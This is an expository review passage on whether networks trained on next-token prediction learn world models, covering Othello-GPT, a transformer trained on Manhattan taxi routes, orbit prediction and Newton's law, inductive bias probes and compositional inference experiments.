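Positions in a game change by fixed rules, but scientists often have to discover the rules from experiments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: what tends to occur together, what happens if someone intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. He has argued that networks trained to predict from passive observations can master only the first. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, reply that text also describes interventions and their results, so a network may learn about causes by predicting text.

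They tested this with invented systems of four variables. Each variable equals a constant, plus a weighted sum of the variables before it, plus a little random noise. The four constants and six weights can each be −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems. They gave each system an arbitrary four-letter name and wrote two kinds of text about it. "Data" strings contained noisy measurements, often taken after an intervention had fixed one or two variables. "Inference" strings contained some observations, a proposed intervention and the correct counterfactual answer.

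Suppose a system sets B to A + 1 plus noise, and someone observes A = 2 and B = 3.1. The noise must have been 0.1, so if A had been 0 in that case, B would have been 1.1. Working this out requires the system's weights and a method for applying them to a particular case.

For 1,000 of the systems, the network saw only data strings, so it could not have memorised the answers. It had to combine what it learned about those systems with a method it had learned from inference strings about others. Its average error in the counterfactual values was 0.016, as low as for the systems with worked examples. Always giving the overall average led to an error of 2.24.

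Linear probes gave more mixed results. They recovered some of the weights from the activations almost perfectly but others only about half the time, where chance was one in three. The network's accurate answers depend on all the weights, so it must encode the others in another form or compute them later. In one example, the researchers changed the activations until a probe read a weight as 1 instead of 0, and the network's answers changed to those the altered system would produce.

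Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that statistical prediction may be sufficient for causal models to emerge. But their network had favorable training conditions, since it saw thousands of strings about every system and the test questions had the same format as the training strings. Real scientific writing rarely covers one system with so many clean, comparable experiments. *CausalNTP* (2026) finds, in theory and in experiments, that plain next-token prediction does not consistently lead a network to rely on true causes when token order differs between training and use.

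### One algorithm or many local rules?

Even if a network represents the board accurately, it may not compute it as a programmer would, with one procedure for turning over discs that applies everywhere. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that the random-game network relies on many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 hold discs, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the player who just moved. The rule doesn't check who owned those discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors.

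The model's rules for legal moves are just as local. There are 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move on some square legal, and Lin and colleagues found neurons in three layers that together detected 75% of them almost perfectly. Each of these neurons detected patterns for only one square. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of only 1.5%, which suggests substantial overlap among neurons. Other neurons tracked how far the game had advanced, which is useful because corner squares are rarely playable early on.

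*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extended the search with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation through a few yes-or-no questions about the board. Short trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern on each square outside the central 16. The probability of the matching move fell to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules clearly matter, but in most cases something else kept the move's probability up.

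Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm. Commenters on the post question whether separate rules are evidence against an algorithm at all. The network has eight layers, so it cannot replay a game of up to 60 steps in sequence. It also cannot update the finished board from the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer, where the earlier layers at the next move cannot use it. It has to combine partial results from many moves at once. Even an ordinary program would look like many unrelated local checks if a machine ran all of its steps in parallel.

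Because the network works from partial results, its computation at each move also has to prepare information for later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, which adjusts the computation at each position only to improve the next prediction at that position. The myopic network represented the board much less accurately and made worse predictions, though its training was also much less stable.

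The local rules are compatible with a world model in the sense used here, because they produce the right board, the network uses that board, and the rules work together even on boards that no game can reach. But they undermine the hope that prediction necessarily leads to the most compact explanation. The network had room for thousands of rules and 20 million games to learn them from, so it had little need for a general one. Networks that learn rules case by case are likely to be weakest on rare cases. That may be why Othello-GPT still makes occasional illegal moves, which a simple program would never make. Similarly, a model that has learned how thousands of familiar molecules behave may do poorly on an unusual one.

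### From tracking the board to choosing a move

There is strong evidence that networks trained on enough suitable games represent the state of the board. Their activations encode the board in a simple form, and changing that encoding changes the predicted moves accordingly. This finding does not automatically apply to every network that predicts moves well. For example, Keyon Vafa and colleagues later found that the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games did not treat the same board as the same state when it was reached through different openings.

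It is less clear whether these networks learn to plan. Random games, like the counter's random moves on the three-by-three board, don't train a predictor to prefer good moves to bad ones. The championship version was trained on goal-directed play, and Li and colleagues found that its predictions depended on many squares beyond those that made a move legal. That fits strategic play, but it could also be imitation. Karvonen's chess network can beat a weak opponent, but it too may only be choosing the kind of move that decent players make in similar positions.

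The maze networks come closer to planning. At each fork, only one branch leads to the target, so predicting the next square correctly requires some information about the rest of the route. The edits show that the networks use their map of the maze, but not whether they compare routes or work back from the target.

In the Othello and chess experiments, every board that researchers read from the activations was the result of moves already in the context. A planner also needs the board that an unplayed move would produce. An outside program could get that board from Othello-GPT by adding a candidate move to the list and running the network again, and could then compare the boards from different moves with a goal. Separate tests are needed to show whether a network can do this internally before it outputs a move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing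 Neural Network*, found representations of future moves in the network of Leela Chess Zero, but that engine was built to win at chess, not to predict text.

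## Does a model that predicts taxi routes contain a map of Manhattan?

Like a move in a board game, each turn on a drive through a city changes a position under fixed rules, and researchers can check results against the real street map. Two teams have examined the same transformer, trained to predict the turns of taxi rides in Manhattan. The first concluded in 2024 that the model was very far from having recovered the street map. The second reported in September 2026 that the model contains a highly faithful map.

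### Three kinds of taxi ride

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They wrote each taxi ride as a sequence containing the pickup and drop-off intersections, then the turns as compass directions such as N or SW, then an end token. The sequence doesn't name the intersections along the way, so a model has to infer them from the turns.

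The researchers built three training collections. The first contained the shortest route for each of 2.9 million real taxi trips. The second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks, in which the taxi took any legal turn with equal probability and the place where it stopped became the drop-off. The drop-off appears at the start of the sequence and helps to predict the turns, because a walk that will end far to the north is more likely to go north. Random walks can therefore train a network to head for a destination, unlike the random moves of the counter on the three-by-three board, which had no stated goal.

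Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 89 million weights on the shortest routes and one with 1.5 billion weights on each of the other two collections. All three networks produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pickup and drop-off pairs, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible. The networks' top-ranked turn was almost always legal.

### Compression and distinction

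Predicting legal turns is weak evidence that a model contains a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A column is illegal only once it is full, so a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. On the taxi map, a typical intersection has exits in two of the eight compass directions, so a random guess is legal about a quarter of the time.

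Another problem is that different squares can have the same legal moves. On the three-by-three board with a wall in the centre, the legal moves from both the bottom middle square and the top middle square are left and right, so a test of the next move can't show whether a network tells the two squares apart. A test of the next two moves can, because "left, up" is legal from the bottom middle square but runs off the board from the top middle square.

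*Distinction* measures this ability. For example, a network should allow "left, up" after a route to the bottom middle square and reject it after a route to the top middle square. Distinction recall is the share of such continuations, valid from one square but not the other, that the network treats correctly. Distinction precision is the share of the differences the network draws that really exist.

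*Compression* measures whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place. From the bottom-left corner, "up, up, right, right" and "right, right, up, up" both lead to the top-right corner, so the same continuations are legal after each. A network fails if it allows "left, left" after one route but not the other. For Manhattan, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked them after another route to the same intersection with the same destination. A pair passed only if the network gave every token in all 30 a probability above 1% after both routes.

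| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides with no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid rides with 1% of turns overridden | 66% | 64% | 100% |
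| Valid rides with 75% of turns overridden | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The random-walk network told different intersections apart almost perfectly, but for half the states tested it did not allow the same continuations after two routes to the same place. This result depends on how many turns ahead the researchers compared and on the 1% threshold. When they compared only the next turn, the network passed every time. At a threshold of 0.01%, it scored 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on distinction recall. At 0.0001%, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. None of the thresholds the researchers tried gave near-perfect scores on both.

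### The tangled map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the networks' routes implied. They sampled routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections and traced them on real streets, adding an invented street only when a route made an illegal turn. The random-walk network's map contained streets labeled "northwest" that headed east, and streets that would have to pass over others. The researchers then took valid routes and corrupted turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. These routes gave a map much closer to the real one, so the researchers concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional mistakes in following a correct map.

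In the detour test, a program sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The networks trained on shortest routes broke down when the program replaced only 1% of turns. The network trained on random walks still produced valid rides 93% of the time when the program replaced half of the turns.

Press coverage blurred this difference. In MIT's 2024 press release *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa said that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. That drop matches the shortest-route network's result, but the random-walk network lost no accuracy at 1%. The program also overrode turns rather than closing streets. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* repeated the 1% figure to support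 the view that language models learn "bags of heuristics", or disconnected rules of thumb, instead of world models.

### Inside the random-walk network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over rides that passed through it and subtracted the overall average. The difference is a direction that stands for that intersection. At layer 18, comparing new activations with these averages gave the correct intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

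The edits are more important evidence, since the original study's probe could already read the position. Beckmann and colleagues chose two intersections that were each one turn from the destination but needed different turns to reach it. While the taxi was at one of them, they subtracted its direction from the activations and added the direction of the other. The network's top choice should then switch to the turn that would reach the destination from the other intersection. For 94% of intersections, it switched in more than half of the test scenes. In 200 scenes they used to tune the edit, it switched 93% of the time. Editing towards a random intersection produced that turn 8% of the time, and the network never chose it without an edit.

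A map also shows which intersections the streets connect. The researchers trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict, from the current activations, which intersection the taxi would reach by turning that way. On intersections left out of their training, the probes were right for 89.2% of legal turns, including turns the taxi did not take. This goes beyond the Othello and chess experiments because the activations contain the information to work out the results of moves not yet made. But the probe does the last step of that calculation itself, so this doesn't show that the network computes the next intersection before it chooses a turn.

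In a second test, the researchers inserted the direction for one intersection and then gave the network a turn as input. For 76.6% of streets, the signal for the correct next intersection grew most. The network therefore updates its position correctly for most streets, at least after a turn appears in its context.

The network computes its current position by updating the positions encoded at earlier tokens, rather than working it out afresh from the whole list of turns. When Beckmann and colleagues erased those earlier positions on rides of 27 to 34 turns, the share of current intersections they could identify fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing the earlier turns instead left the share at 99%.

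### A compass for the destination

The activations also encode the direction of the destination as an angle, which the researchers call the goal compass and could read with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi drove roughly that way. When they removed it, more than 99% of turns remained legal, but the share of rides reaching destinations 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%. The network thus represents which turns are possible separately from which turns lead towards the goal.

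Always driving towards the destination is simpler than planning because it requires no comparison of routes, but it can lead a taxi into a dead end that a planner would have avoided. The experiments did not test whether the network compares routes before it predicts the first turn.

The network could also produce more direct routes than it normally did. Its routes averaged 3.7 times the length of the shortest route because the random walks in its training data wandered. By changing the activations along a single direction, Beckmann and colleagues cut the average to 1.26 times, although the share of routes that ended at the destination fell from 94.7% to 88.6%. Adam Karvonen's chess network similarly played below its ability when the game so far suggested weak players.

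### Overlapping intersections

If the network has such a good map, its illegal turns need another explanation. Each layer has 1,600 numbers to represent about 4,500 intersections, so it can't give every intersection a direction at right angles to all the others. Instead, the network lets the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The average angle between an intersection's direction and the closest other intersection's direction is 48 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for directions that don't overlap.

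At an angle of 48 degrees, a signal for the true intersection also registers on the neighbour at about 0.67 of its strength. If the true signal has a strength of 400, the neighbour reads 268, and random noise has to raise the neighbour's reading by more than 132 relative to the true intersection's before the neighbour looks like the true position. If the true signal weakens to 150, the neighbour reads about 100, and a difference of 50 is enough. Noise in the network is typically about that large.

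The signal is weakest when a taxi has made many turns but is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in the training data. Training rides began a median of 9 turns from the destination, compared with 32 for the test rides that produced the tangled map. Only 5.4% of states in those test rides came after at least 60 turns with at least 20 still to go, but they accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns.

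When the network confuses two intersections, its next turn is usually still legal, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions in its activations. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. The positions encoded at earlier tokens can then correct the confusion.

Removing noise from the position signal cut the probability of an illegal turn by 80% when an overlapping intersection had displaced the true one, and by 90% when the true intersection was still the strongest but others were raising the probability of illegal turns. These two kinds of overlap account for about half of the illegal turns. In another 29%, the position signal was so weak that an almost unrelated intersection displaced the true one. In 16%, a signal that makes the network end its ride was active far from the destination.

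### The original tests reconsidered

This account changes how to interpret the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and found that the network encoded the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. They then kept the pairs fixed and moved only the destination. Compression was 0.98 when the destination was 1 to 4 turns away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 turns away. The longer continuations took the network into the situations where it loses its position. This fits the original finding that the network always passed when the test covered only the next turn.

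A poor network can also raise its compression score by giving the same wrong continuations after both routes. Early in training, a similar network scored 0.40 when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets.

In the detour test, a single forced turn did not noticeably weaken the position signal, but repeated forced turns drove the taxi far from its destination. The illegal turns clustered on long rides and were often turns that would have been legal at another intersection, whereas the errors in Vafa and colleagues' check fell at random. This may be why the check gave a less tangled map.

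To test whether a weak position signal caused the failures, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the true intersection after every turn. The share of rides in the mapping test without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. (The original study had measured 51% on detours, with a standard error of five points.)

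The improvement shows that the network can use its map better when its position signal is stronger. But the repair requires an outside program that always has the taxi's correct location, and more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. Some of these failures may come from noise that the edit did not remove, and others from gaps in the map, since the probes did not recover the next intersection for about one legal turn in ten.

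### Why the routes matter

The networks trained on shortest routes gave very different results when Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to them.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where the position edit works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
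| Next intersection recovered | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose full set of legal turns was recovered | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The networks trained on shortest routes had usable information about direction but only a poor map. The 12.7% figure probably understates what the activations contain, because in a separate comparison a trained probe identified the current intersection with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the averaging method. However, edits along the probe's directions redirected the taxi less often than edits based on averages. The activations contained the taxi's position, but neither method found a form of it that the network used reliably.

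The kind of route seems to explain the gap. To predict a shortest route, a network needs to find only the best turn, and many streets rarely appear. Random walks use every legal turn equally often, so a network has to learn them all. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where compression was 0.98 for the network trained on random games and 0 for the one trained on championship games. The amount of training doesn't explain the gap. The shortest-route network was smaller and had far less data than the random-walk network, but the network trained on routes with traffic was just as large and processed more tokens in training, 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion.

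*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast on four-by-four grids. Every training sequence described a new grid with new names for its squares, so the networks had to work out the map from the context. The network trained on random walks predicted legal steps on five-by-five grids with 98.3% accuracy. From the eighth of its twelve layers on, it no longer needed the directions of earlier moves, because it had combined them into a position. A network trained to give shortest paths solved its own task perfectly, but on five-by-five grids it got only 3.6% of the paths between opposite edges right. Its accuracy depended on the earlier directions at every layer. The comparison is imperfect because the training program scored this network only on the path, not on the walk that described the grid.

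### Having a map and using it reliably

Vafa and colleagues judge whether a model has recovered a map by its outputs, which must allow exactly the sequences that the map allows. By that definition, the random-walk network still fails, because it sometimes takes streets that don't exist. But Beckmann and colleagues' results undermine the further inference that incoherent routes must come from an incoherent map. A model with an accurate map could also produce bad routes if it lost track of the car's location.

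A network can become more reliable without getting a better map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained smaller networks on the same random walks, some of them with the added task of predicting their own next internal state. Training took six passes through the data because the single pass used in the original study was not enough for performance to level off. Beckmann and colleagues examined the small network that had only ordinary next-token training. They could identify intersections as well as in the large network but recovered fewer streets (81.9% compared with 89.2%). Yet the small network encoded the wrong intersection at 0.56% of steps in the mapping test, compared with 1.52% for the large one, and it completed 77.5% of detour rides.

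The abilities also appear at different times during training. Beckmann and colleagues trained another network of the small design and examined it at intervals. After 1,500 updates, the activations for 87% of intersections indicated exactly the right legal turns, but the researchers could reliably identify only 9% of intersections from the activations, and only 3.3% of test rides stayed on real streets. By the end of training, after 300,000 updates, they could reliably identify 99.6% of intersections, and 95% of rides stayed on real streets.

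A correct map doesn't help someone following a model's directions if the model loses track of its position, so the difference between the two failures matters more for deciding what to fix. A network that lacks the map needs data that reveal it, while one that has the map but loses its place on long rides may improve with training on more long rides, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest. Manhattan is a favourable case for learning a map because its streets don't change, every turn has one definite result, and the random walks passed along the average street more than 400,000 times.

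## When does prediction yield general rules instead of shortcuts?

In the Manhattan experiments, networks could predict legal turns almost perfectly whether or not they had learned an accurate map of the streets. Planets' positions can also be predicted without knowing the law of gravity. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out laws that predict each planet's position on an elliptical orbit with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects and tides. Researchers have tested whether a transformer trained on orbits learns Newton's law.

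### Accurate orbits and a false law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up to the 2024 taxi study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that every position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data.

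Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network used forces to predict orbits, it should need only a few examples to learn to output those forces. The researchers fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further on a small set of examples of the new task. These examples were 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

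They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's answers. Five samples of answers produced five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One formula, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), depended only on the planet's mass and not on distance.

The individual formulas mean little, because such a search returns its best fit even when the answers are mostly noise. But the same search found Newton's law in all five samples when run on the answers of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so the fault lay in the network's answers.

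### The inductive bias probe

Many rules can fit the same small set of examples, so a learner's predictions on new cases show which rules it favours. This preference is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues developed a general test for it, the inductive bias probe. On the three-by-three board with a wall in the centre, the probe would work as follows.

1. Label each of the eight squares 0 or 1 at random.
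2. Take 100 lists of moves and give each list the label of the square where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples.
4. Record the labels that this copy predicts for a fixed set of new lists.
5. Repeat the procedure 100 times with new random labels, always starting from the original network.

Two lists that end on the same square, such as "up, up, right, right" and "right, right, up, up", should always get the same label. Two lists that end on different squares should agree about half the time, because the labels are random. The researchers scored both properties from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Both scores are needed because a network that gave every list the same label would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

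A linear probe can show that a network's activations contain the state, while the inductive bias probe shows whether the network relies on the state when it learns something new. The inductive bias probe also doesn't depend on how the network encodes the state, whereas linear probes on Othello-GPT failed until researchers labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

For the orbits, the researchers replaced the random labels with simple functions of each planet's relative position, velocity and mass. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. The team also tested networks trained on Othello and on moves along a line of five positions, and applied the same procedure to networks with random starting weights for comparison. The table includes an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

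| | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Line, transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line, transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Line, LSTM, trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer, random weights | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The trained networks' top-ranked moves were legal at least 99% of the time. Yet on the Othello probe, the trained transformer did no better than the one with random weights, and it was worse at telling boards apart. It had more trouble when two boards allowed the same next moves (a score of 0.46) than when they didn't (0.63). Next-token training directly rewards a network for finding the legal moves, and these networks seem to have grouped boards by which moves were legal. When the researchers fine-tuned another type of network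 to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

Random labels are a severe test, however, because only a board's exact identity predicts its label. The Othello lists were also short, with at most ten moves. When Vafa and colleagues used more natural tasks, training on moves helped a great deal, for example raising the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%. The network had learned something reusable about the board, even if it had not learned the complete board.

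### Does fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning can erase the knowledge it is meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network's weights unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates. After fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force.

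Fine-tuning had weakened the signals for speed and distance but left the signal for mass intact. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning examples, in which the star always had the same mass. That could explain the failure on our solar system, but it is a weaker explanation for the 9,000 simulated systems, where the stars' masses varied and the network still implied no sensible law. Even before fine-tuning, the probe's readings were off by about a quarter on average, so the network's representation of force was already rough.

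A fine-tuning test can make a network look better than it was, as well as worse. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulated supernova, which none of them had learned to predict well. Linear probes' estimates of the star's internal energy had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values, but a fully fine-tuned network reached 0.71 because it had learned the task from the new examples. Still, knowledge that is lost during fine-tuning is of little use to someone who wants to adapt a network to a new task.

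### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to the 7,000 bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so bin 3,500 is no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, and the model has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the trained orbit network, the best linear fit between these lists and the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86. The network had the rough order right but had lost the fine detail, so a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. It therefore lacked the accurate distances it needed to compute the force between two bodies.

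In experiments on a simpler, one-dimensional motion, the error in this internal ruler followed a regular law:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as many training tokens to get an equally good ruler. Giving the network longer lists of numbers barely helped.

Liu and colleagues then fed the network the coordinates without bins. Small errors built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions in the training context fixed this, because the network learned to continue correctly from slightly wrong positions. With the best settings for each method, the network without bins predicted more accurately than the one with bins at every amount of data.

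The model still had not learned Newtonian mechanics. When it could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

Two positions are enough for Newton's method. If Δt is the time between observations, then approximately

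next position = 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

Suppose a planet moves at speed 1 on a circle of radius 1, with an observation every 0.2 time units. Its last two observed positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity's acceleration of (−1, 0) shifts this prediction by 0.04 to (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to this acceleration, while one given 100 can fit an ellipse and follow it.

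The researchers' own design choices contributed a good deal to this success. They chose a context of two positions because they knew Newton's equations need exactly two. They placed the sun at the centre, used a single planet and one time interval, and fixed the strength of the sun's pull at 1. The network therefore never had to infer the mass of a star, which two positions don't reveal. They also used only linear probes to test for forces and did not fine-tune the network on new tasks.

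Prediction alone favoured the ellipses, which gave smaller errors over long stretches of an orbit. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the planets also didn't pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and could be predicted without using forces. An ellipse is a shortcut in this setting because it predicts the orbit well only until a passing star disturbs it.

Whether such a shortcut survives depends on how varied the training data is. Experiments with random walks through Manhattan showed this for maps. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports that Kawata and colleagues found a similar effect theoretically. A transformer trained on varied data learns to look up information by its content, which also works on new kinds of input, while one trained on uniform data learns to rely on position in the sequence, which doesn't. The switch from one to the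 other is abrupt.

### Facts that follow from a rule

A learner that has found a general rule should be able to work out facts it has never seen. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested this in invented worlds with 1,024 numbered states and a few actions. In one world, "right" always undoes "left", so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from state 1 to state 2. They withheld 5% of such facts from training, choosing only those that could be deduced from the rule and the remaining facts.

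They trained networks on the same two-step paths in two ways. In next-state training, the input includes the intermediate state, so the network might read "7, left, 3, left" and have to predict the final state. In compositional training, it reads only "7, left, left" and has to predict the final state without the 3.

Networks with next-state training learned every fact in the training data, but their accuracy on the withheld ones was no better than chance. This held for transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models. Accuracy on withheld facts never exceeded 0.4%, even when the researchers increased the transformers from 0.33 million weights to 10 million, the worlds from 1,024 states to 8,192, and training to as many as 300,000 steps. Compositional training in the largest world gave 97%. Ten million weights is tiny by current standards, but accuracy showed no sign of improving with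 size.

Compositional training averaged 96% across three kinds of rule: one action undoes another, the order of two actions makes no difference, and one action equals two others in succession. Detkov and Thomson's explanation is that a network that sees the intermediate states can treat each step separately and store every pair of state and action like an entry in a table. When the intermediate state is hidden, the network has to carry some representation of it from one action to the next.

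This may also help explain the earlier successes with games and maps, because Othello transcripts and taxi rides never show the boards or the intersections.

The same contrast appeared in a simulated house, where a network predicted what a moving camera would see. Stepping forward and then right should lead to the same view as stepping right and then forward. The network got 51% of the withheld views right with next-view training, barely better than the 44% from shifting the previous picture. It got 93% right with compositional training.

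### One more step of inference

Some facts can be inferred only from other facts that also have to be inferred. In some buildings, going forward and then right always leads to the same room as going right and then forward. If forward leads from room 1 to room 0, right leads from room 0 to room 2, and right leads from room 1 to room 3, then forward must lead from room 3 to room 2. Detkov and Thomson assign this conclusion a proof depth of 1 because it takes one round of inference. If the network first had to infer that right leads from room 1 to room 3, the depth would be 2.

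After compositional training on two-step paths, a transformer got 95% of facts right at depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4, and did no better than chance at greater depths. Training on four-step paths raised accuracy at depth 2 to 95%, but accuracy at the greatest depths levelled off at about 20%. The network learned the deeper facts later, and only 3% of its correct inferences came before it had the necessary premises right, compared with the 11% expected if the order were unrelated to the premises. Training therefore seems to spread a rule's consequences slowly, one step at a time.

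Learning the rule also takes many examples. In a world where one action has the same effect as two others in succession, compositional training produced 93% accuracy on the withheld facts when 922 training examples illustrated the rule. Accuracy was 24% with 256 examples and 2% with 31.

### The same gap in language models

Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned language models with 270 million to 4 billion weights on family relations and successions taken from Wikidata, with the people renamed. One set of sentences gave the middle person, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both sets also included the single relations. They used ordinary next-token prediction to train on both sets, and only the wording differed.

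| Withheld fact | Middle person named | Middle person left out |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor, from successor | about 1% | 45% |
| Grandparent, from two parents | about 1% | 73% |
| Child, from parent | failed | failed |

The 1% is an average over the first two relations. The 73% should be discounted somewhat, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" comes close to stating that Vera is Dana's grandparent. Removing such paths in an invented world lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%. The models had to answer from what fine-tuning had stored in their weights, without the premises in the prompt or a chain of thought. The result therefore concerns what training makes a model infer on its own, and doesn't mean that a model can't combine two facts given in its prompt.

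The networks failed the test in the last row of the table because parents can have several children. In an invented family tree where every parent had exactly one child, compositional training recovered 99% of the withheld relations. Accuracy fell to 63% when parents had a 10% chance of a second child, and to 3% or less when the chance was 75% or more. Biochemistry is likely to pose the same problem, because one enzyme often acts on several molecules. The networks also never learned that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start, even when they trained on paths long enough to complete the cycle.

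### Predicting more than the next token

If next-token prediction lets a network rely on local rules, a different training target might not. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle et al., 2024) proposed multi-token prediction, in which extra output layers predict several later tokens at the same time as the next one. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, uses a version of this method (*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, 2026). Gloeckle and colleagues' models summarised text better than an ordinary model, but on multiple-choice tests a model with 7 billion weights did no better when trained to predict two tokens and slightly worse with four. One reason for the limited gains may be that ordinary training already gives models information about later tokens. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) starts from the observation that standard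 language models contain a large amount of this information.

Training a network to predict further ahead can also teach it steps that break the rules. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. C and D both lead to E, so a network that has to predict E two steps in advance learns similar representations for them. This is useful, but it also makes the network more likely to predict a step from A to D, which doesn't exist. On a random graph of 100 nodes, predicting four tokens instead of one lowered the total probability of legal moves from 99.5% to 98.5%.

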